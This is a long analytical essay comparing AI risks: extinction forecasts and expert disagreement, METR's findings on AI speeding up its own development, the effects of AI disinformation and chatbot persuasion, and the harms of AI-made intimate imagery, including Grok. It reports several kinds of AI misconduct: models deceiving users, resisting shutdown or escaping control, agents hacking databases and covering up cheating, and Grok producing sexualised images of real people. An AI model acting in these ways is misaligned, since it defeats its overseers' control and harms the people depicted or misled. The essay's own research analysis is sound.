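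Some efforts to reduce the risk may raise it. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about powerful AI, and the company's release of ChatGPT in 2022 intensified the race to build it. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is only 2% of what it would be if the project were certain to lower the risk. If the two chances were reversed, the project would do more harm than good on average, and nobody can estimate the chances precisely enough to tell which case they are in.

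Safety researchers answer that they can test their work indirectly. They can measure how often a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, and whether a change in training reduces this. The results are real, but turning them into a number such as 3 in 100 million still takes judgement, because the researchers have to guess how a much more capable system would behave and whether companies would use the method. Jones's figures also depend on how well the spending works. A large expected loss gives people a reason to look for ways to reduce it, but doesn't show that they have found one. How much others are already spending also matters.

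### How far the estimates spread

The calculation also requires a probability, and experts disagree on it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the highest p(doom), 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts his near zero.

The most careful attempt to narrow the gap between forecasts of extinction began in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, to make forecasts and read one another's reasons. They had four months and could win money for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert on a given danger put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed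 most about AI, and the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from it at 0.38%.

The experts weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. The experts may have joined because they understood the danger, or they may have picked up their estimates from friends there, and the tournament couldn't show which explanation was right.

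In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and talking on video calls. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

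The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. They were unlikely to settle these disagreements soon. Answering the most useful question they found about events before 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between them, on average.

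The sceptics and the worried group were much closer over a longer period. When asked about the chance of extinction or other severe harms, such as a collapse in population or well-being, over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute is therefore about when AI will do serious damage and whether the damage will be total.

### Tools and agents

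Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

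The less worried experts tended to know less about safety research. 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the tendency that would lead even a paperclip-making machine to resist shutdown. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who did not.

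Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be partly right, but the survey can't show it. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Giving people an article to read made no clear difference to their views, and only about one in ten of those invited took part.

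### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive are connected to p(doom), though the two are different. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI was still just a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

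Someone who accepts both figures and gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance has an overall estimate of 4.4% (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2). If she raises that chance to 70% because of new evidence, her estimate rises to 7.6%, although she has learned nothing about whether AI would turn on people.

Such evidence came on 5 November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the figure on Anthropic's own index of test results as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration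 to AI's help with the research, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

Self-acceleration matters to the extinction argument because it could make AI capable enough to escape human control before anyone has learned how to prevent that. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also thought the index might exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful,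 to avoid helping competitors go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates earlier. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. It had grown more cautious by January 2026, when The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's model now predicted superintelligence in 2034. By April the group had started moving its dates earlier, but in August its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, still saw only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

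In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's findings. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

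Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the group has gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against plans that would fail if one took longer to arrive. That advice seems sound, given that the group's dates moved later and then earlier by several years within twelve months.

The new forecasts make preventing extinction more urgent for anyone who already takes the risk seriously, because they leave less time to do it. They should matter less to someone who thinks even very capable AI will remain a tool. Lifland and colleagues also believe companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue its intended goals, but METR's measurements of speed can't establish whether they are right about this.

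### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of millions of them. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which has never happened, by counting craters and calculating orbits. Forecasters of AI doom have neither past cases nor a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasts are therefore guesses, and that writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements.

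The tournament has produced some evidence for them. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may be less affected by the format, but nobody knows how much less.

Accuracy on short-term questions also hasn't shown whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 tournament questions to be resolved. Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. But forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought extinction was.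 The superforecasters' larger error about AI progress is a reason to be wary of their very low extinction estimates, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right.

Two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of doom argue in a Breakthrough Journal essay that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, and that focusing on it has distracted people from the misuse of AI by governments and criminals. They would rather examine particular routes to disaster than argue about p(doom). They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

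They are right that a policymaker doesn't need the threat of extinction to justify action. If only people now alive count, a war that killed 2 billion would be a quarter as bad as extinction, and preventing it would also belong near the top of the list. They are less convincing when they use current systems' lack of a will of their own to play down the danger of AI acting against its makers' wishes. They describe AI agents from OpenAI that hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating because training had rewarded such tactics. A far more capable system could do great damage in the same way without being conscious or wanting anything.

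Defenders of p(doom) reply that governments still have to decide what to do about a risk, even if they refuse to put a number on it. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were negligible or beyond its power to reduce. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. Rough estimates can be enough if every plausible estimate would lead to the same decision.

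On Jones's values, spending 1% of US GDP a year for 20 years costs about $17,200 per person and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone's death by about 0.17 percentage points. The sceptics' median estimate of the entire risk was 0.12%, so the programme would not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk, unless future people count as well. The worried group put the risk at 20%, so removing a hundredth of it would be enough to justify the spending.

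Someone who can't tell which group is right might take a simple average of the two medians, which is about 10%. A geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher number, is about 1.5%. The programme would have to remove a sixtieth of the danger if the risk is 10% and a ninth if it is 1.5%, so even the choice of average greatly affects how much a government should be willing to spend.

It makes much less difference to the comparison with intimate-image abuse. Even at a 0.12% chance of extinction, the expected loss among people now alive would be up to 384 million life-years. If each victim of image abuse lost the equivalent of 0.1 life-years, it would take 3.8 billion victims to match that loss.

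## How much damage does AI-made disinformation do?

Disinformation is harder than intimate-image abuse to compare with extinction, because nobody can simply count its victims. A false video about a politician does most of its public damage only if other people see it, believe it and act differently as a result. Those who rank disinformation low usually accept that AI has made false content very easy to produce, but they doubt that this content changes many minds.

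### Why more fakes may make little difference

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) set out this view early in the AI boom, in *Misinformation reloaded*. They argued that people who wanted false stories could already find plenty online for free, and that many of these stories went unnoticed. People's attention is also limited. If a commuter reads twenty posts on the way to work, a million new fakes would still be competing for those twenty places.

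In their account, demand matters more than supply. A small group of very active users reads most of the misinformation. These people have no special access to it, but they seek it out because they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in corrupt ones.

Simon and colleagues argue that better-looking fakes wouldn't change this much. Propagandists have had Photoshop for decades, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would rarely see the fakes. AI can also help honest journalists. Misleading content is so rare beside reliable news that AI would have to boost its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and the researchers accept that AI could do more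 harm elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, compared the argument with the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A street magician made the fake Biden call in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but a voice impersonator could have done it about as easily.

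Crude fakes were also far more common than AI-made ones. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which recorded false claims about the 2024 US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content. Kapoor and Narayanan think crude fakes succeed because people are less sceptical of messages they already agree with.

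The price comparison is convincing for single fakes but less so for large numbers of them. At $300 each, 39 fakes cost less than $12,000, while 100,000 would cost $30 million. AI removes most of the $30 million cost. Whether this saving matters depends on the argument about attention, because fakes that nobody watches won't mislead anyone.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another reason why AI deception has been less common than many fact-checkers expected. Political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking a rival, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is the main reason, deceptive fakes could become much more common once those fears fade, but weaker enforcement should make little difference if the main reason is a lack of demand.

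### The US midterms of 2026

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. These ads are a useful test because a campaign can pay to put its video on television, while someone with a fake account has to hope that people notice it.

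One AI-generated ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. More than 90% of the money spent on such ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to Alabama Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

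The ads may still have had an effect despite these results. Many polls had already predicted a Democratic victory, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Measuring the effect would have required showing the ads to some voters at random, keeping them from others, and comparing how the two groups voted. In March, strategists and other experts said that such ads seemed to be working, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). After November, strategists told Alabama Public Radio that the ads had not been pivotal, but neither judgement was based on a measurement of votes.

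Many of the ads were also poor tests of whether AI can deceive people. One put El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "definitely not communism". Others only used AI to improve the visuals, according to the Wesleyan researchers in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). A Texan programmer recalled thinking that the AI ads he saw were clearly fake, but couldn't remember anything else about them.

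Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects voters to be unable to tell AI ads from ordinary ones by 2028. More realistic ads could matter a lot if voters resisted the 2026 ads because they looked absurd, but should matter little if crude fakes already work as well as good ones.

Covert foreign campaigns had more trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 150,000 posts and over 1,000 automated accounts to target American, Israeli and French elections. US intelligence agencies thought foreign efforts to sway the midterms were minimal overall. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some operations may still come to light.

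### Experiments with chatbots

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, on how much conversations with chatbots change political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

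Giving the chatbot personal information added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though people often fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each reader. The number of factual claims it made mattered much more. False claims didn't seem to work better than true ones, and telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But the most persuasive chatbots were wrong more often, with nearly 30% of their claims inaccurate.

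*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with proven persuaders, including four world debating champions. The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points further. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

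The AI's advantage came from speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. So AI doesn't give liars an advantage over honest campaigners, but they face little penalty for lying.

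Chatbots seem to move support for candidates less than opinions on policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for a leading candidate in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Traditional video ads usually have a smaller effect.

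Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective way to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might therefore be better at getting a party's supporters to vote than at converting its opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

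### From a changed opinion to a changed election

A four-point shift in support on a 100-point scale doesn't mean a four-point swing in the vote, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 will probably still vote for the opponent.

Suppose 5 million people vote in a state and the winner leads by 50,000. To reverse the result, a propagandist has to switch just over 25,000 votes. If one conversation in fifty switches a vote, that takes about 1.25 million conversations, or one for every four voters. If the lead is only 5,000 votes, it takes about 125,000. The one-in-fifty rate is a guess, but the example shows why AI persuasion is much more likely to decide a very close race than an ordinary one.

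Finding people willing to have those conversations is difficult. The participants in these experiments were taking paid surveys, and few voters would choose to argue about tax policy with a campaign's chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, for online content in general, a popular post often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than a typical one, but a persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An unconvincing falsehood can therefore have more effect when a celebrity posts it than a convincing one posted by an unknown account.

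The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift one model produced remained after a month. In the later comparison with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they voted. Its opponents could also use chatbots.

Disinformation may reach a wide audience through chatbots because people go to them for information. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would reach millions of people without buying advertisements, which would be a danger even if propagandists never learned to spread their own material.

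Others worry about coordinated AI personas, which are accounts that pose as ordinary people and hold conversations over weeks or months. Several could agree with one another in a forum, leading a newcomer to mistake a fringe opinion for a common one. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, calling it entirely speculative. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

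Such operations once needed many human writers, and AI removes that limit. It can also reword each post slightly, which the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helps posts get past moderation. But the accounts still have to pass platforms' identity checks and attract real users, which the China-linked groups on X mostly failed to do. The warning is plausible, but evidence that AI can persuade people in paid surveys doesn't show that a network of fake accounts posing as friends can persuade them in a forum.

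### The liar's dividend and the loss of trust

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. A minister filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI has changed political misinformation much, still list it among the real dangers of AI-made content.

People were dismissing real recordings as fake before today's AI tools existed. By 2017, Donald Trump was questioning whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of his own remarks about women, was authentic. Simon and colleagues cite limited evidence that such denials can help politicians, but they think whether the denials work depends more on party loyalty and existing trust than on technology. Cheap AI probably makes the denials easier to believe, though the evidence they cite doesn't show by how much.

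People can also honestly mistake real footage for AI-made footage. A video of the British MP Rachael Maskell looked AI-made because her mouth didn't seem to match her words, according to the technology magazine Verdict. It was real footage from 2015, which people were sharing as if it were new.

Fakes can also confuse the evidence about real events. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an AI-generated picture showed Pretti kneeling with an agent's pistol pointed at his head. Mainstream news media and at least one US lawmaker circulated it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. Anyone who wanted to cast doubt on the real killing could then point to the fake, and a study of election results would not measure that harm.

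Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thinks the slow loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes. Short experiments are badly suited to detecting that loss because they compare people who saw a fake with people who didn't, at the same time and in the same country. If ten years of fakes have made everyone there more suspicious, the comparison will show no difference between the two groups.

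Studies of a single exposure may also miss effects that build up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over many. If the same is true of fakes, researchers could learn little from an experiment with one video about the effects of seeing fakes over a lifetime.

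Trust can fall for many reasons, which complicates the case for fearing this slow damage. Kapoor and Narayanan blame political polarisation for much of the distrust of the media, and also point to two decades of falling revenue for journalism. *Misinformation reloaded* also raises the concern that alarm about AI fakes could make people distrust accurate news.

In an experiment reported in *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a general warning about AI as a source lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the claims afterwards did reduce the article's influence.

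The possible loss of trust is a better reason to rank disinformation high than anything that happened in the midterms, but it is still mostly a hypothesis. People who rank disinformation low have better evidence about elections than about trust, because researchers have looked for large effects on elections and not found them. Experiments have found no damage to trust, but they could hardly have detected it, so they don't show that the damage is small.

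### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks misinformation and disinformation second among 33 global risks over the next two years and fourth over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The high ranking of misinformation and disinformation appears to contradict the claim that false content does little damage.

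The ranking is based on opinions about severity, though, not measured harm. In August and September 2025 the World Economic Forum asked leaders and experts in business, government, universities and other organisations to rate the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, and averaged the scores from 1,105 people. They did not give separate probabilities, and their scores covered all false information, whether or not it was made with AI.

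The survey's definition also assumes that disinformation changes public opinion, which is the point in dispute. The World Economic Forum defines this risk as false information that spreads widely, "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Someone who thinks AI fakes rarely change minds could still score the risk highly, because the definition describes falsehoods that have already shifted public opinion.

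Misinformation and disinformation ranked lower, in fifth place, when the same survey asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. 7% chose it, and fewer than 1% chose "online harms", a category that includes harassment and the sexual abuse of children online. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable in five years could also accept the two-year ranking and still put extinction first, because the ranking doesn't look that far ahead.

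### What would move disinformation up the list?

The most useful new evidence would come from outside paid surveys. If a campaign offered a persuasive chatbot to a random half of the voters in a district, and the two halves then voted differently, the argument that people won't pay attention would become much weaker. Proof that a popular chatbot had shifted the votes of people who came to it for neutral advice would be even more worrying, since those people are already paying attention.

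Researchers could test whether AI fakes make people distrust genuine recordings by following the same people for years, some in countries with many fakes and some in countries with few. They could show both groups genuine and fake recordings, and see whether people in the countries with many fakes became less willing to believe the genuine ones. They would also have to account for polarisation and the decline of journalism.

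Even strong evidence that AI fakes change election results might not move disinformation above extinction. If fakes put a worse government in power and its policies killed 100,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss would be 4 million life-years. By the same rough measure, the sceptics' 0.12% chance of extinction is an expected loss of up to 384 million life-years, as much as 96 times larger. Evidence that fakes had decided even one such election could still change how disinformation compares with economic upheaval. The comparison with extinction would also change if false content made a larger catastrophe more likely.

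## How much harm does AI-made intimate imagery do?

Unlike disinformation, a fake nude can do serious harm even if only three classmates see it, so the number of victims matters more than the number of views. Researchers have only recently begun asking people whether someone has made fake nudes of them, and the highest estimate of the share of adults affected is almost eight times the lowest.

### Adults

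In a survey of more than 16,000 people across ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1.8% to 14.1% across studies of adults.

The 14.1% comes from a survey that Asher Flynn, one of the same researchers, published with others in 2022. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that 11.3% of respondents said someone had created deepfake or digitally altered images of them without consent, 10.4% said someone had shared such images, and 10.1% said someone had threatened to share them. Many people reported more than one of these, and 864 people (14.1%) reported at least one. The survey also counted images altered without AI.

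These definitions lead to very different numbers of victims. In a country with 50 million adults, slightly fewer than the UK has, the survey results would translate as follows:

| What counts as abuse | Share of adults | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Someone generated intimate images of the person | 2.2% | 1.1 million |
| Someone created altered images of the person, with or without AI | 11.3% | 5.7 million |
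| Someone created, shared or threatened to share such images | 14.1% | 7.1 million |

Threats and sharing explain only a small part of the gap, since the figure for creation alone is five times the 2.2%. The rest probably comes from counting images altered without AI, and from differences in who answered and where they lived. The lower figure is safer to use for AI-made images. Both surveys came before the surge of sexual images on X in January 2026, so the true share may have risen since.

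AI-made images are also a small part of intimate-image abuse. Almost a quarter of the respondents in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) had experienced such abuse. Threats to share images were the most common kind, and digitally altered images were the least common. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found that many estimates combine deepfakes with "revenge pornography", which usually means real images that a former partner shares.

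### Children and teenagers

The most careful figures for children come from *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report by UNICEF's research office, Innocenti. In 2024 and 2025, interviewers surveyed about 9,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in nine countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia. They asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me", and any answer other than "never" counted. The share averaged 2%, ranging from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia. Innocenti estimates this amounts to 1.1 million children in one year.

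UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), an earlier statement from the same project, put the total at 1.2 million across 11 countries. It said that one child in 25 was affected in some of them, but those were the worst-affected countries, and the nine-country average is one in 50.

The totals are less precise than they look. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 children in each country, so Pakistan's 1.2% represents roughly 12 children. From those 12, UNICEF Innocenti estimates 280,000 victims, a quarter of the nine-country total. If six more or six fewer children had answered yes, the estimate would have changed by about 140,000.

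Other surveys of young people report higher rates. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, found that 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States had been victims of sexual deepfakes, though its sample included young adults. Another survey that Flynn and colleagues cite found that 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to create sexual images of them. Flynn and colleagues warn that the studies used different methods, and a result so far above the others needs confirmation.

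Surveys that ask about deepfakes in general can't show how much harm AI-made intimate imagery does. Renzella et al. (2026), in *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, asked school students whether deepfakes of them existed, sexual or not. They found that 12.1% of boys and 6% of girls said yes, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of those deepfakes may have been jokes between friends.

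Many more children worry about the abuse than report it. In UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), 26% of children across ten countries said they were concerned about people using AI to make fake sexual images. That is close to the 32% who worried about false information and nearly twice the 14% who worried that AI would take their future job.

### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

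The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual images of children online and works to have them removed. The growth in its figures for illegal AI-generated material depends heavily on what it counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many images, and shows a rise from 193 to 491. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives the largest increase, 26,362%, but covers only videos, which rose from 13 to 3,440.

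If these figures use the same definitions, the number of still images fell in 2025. The 2024 total must have been about 7,000, nearly all still images, and subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves about 4,600. In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That is nearly twice the monthly rate in 2024. But the counts also depend on how hard analysts look and how much the public reports.

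Children's own reports show a clearer rise. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In 2025 it received 397 reports that included images the child believed were fake, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). It received 420 in the first six months of 2026. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI, and the option to mark an image as fake was new in 2025, so part of the increase may come from more children using it.

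### Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the network, to sexualise real photos of women and children. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that it created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

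The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, reached a higher estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Its researchers classified 12,995 (65%) of a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, which implies only about 100 such images in the sample.

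The estimate of three million images doesn't show how many people were victims. The researchers counted pictures of people in swimwear as well as in sexual positions. They did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. One user may have altered a photo of himself, and another may have made 50 images of the same woman. If half the images were consensual or showed nobody real, and each victim appeared in ten of the rest, there would be 150,000 victims, which is still a great many for one product in 11 days.

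X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and Indonesia and Malaysia said they would block Grok. X added further restrictions on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in photos, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship.

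Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*). Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

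The episode suggests that cheap production matters more for sexual images than for disinformation, because more fake nudes can mean more victims even if few people see them. Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. Their accounts also indicated that easy access to the technology and a sense of anonymity had made the abuse easier to commit.

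### How many victims are women and girls?

News reports often say that 96% or 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99% of the people in them are women. Flynn and colleagues trace these numbers to media and cybersecurity reports. The 96% comes from a 2019 count of online videos by the security company Deeptrace. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, that 99% of the targets of abuse on deepfake pornography sites are female entertainers.

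These figures cover videos on public websites, so they count a singer who appears in 1,000 videos 1,000 times and omit fakes shared only in a school group chat. They are good evidence that public sexual deepfakes almost always show women, but they don't establish what share of victims are women.

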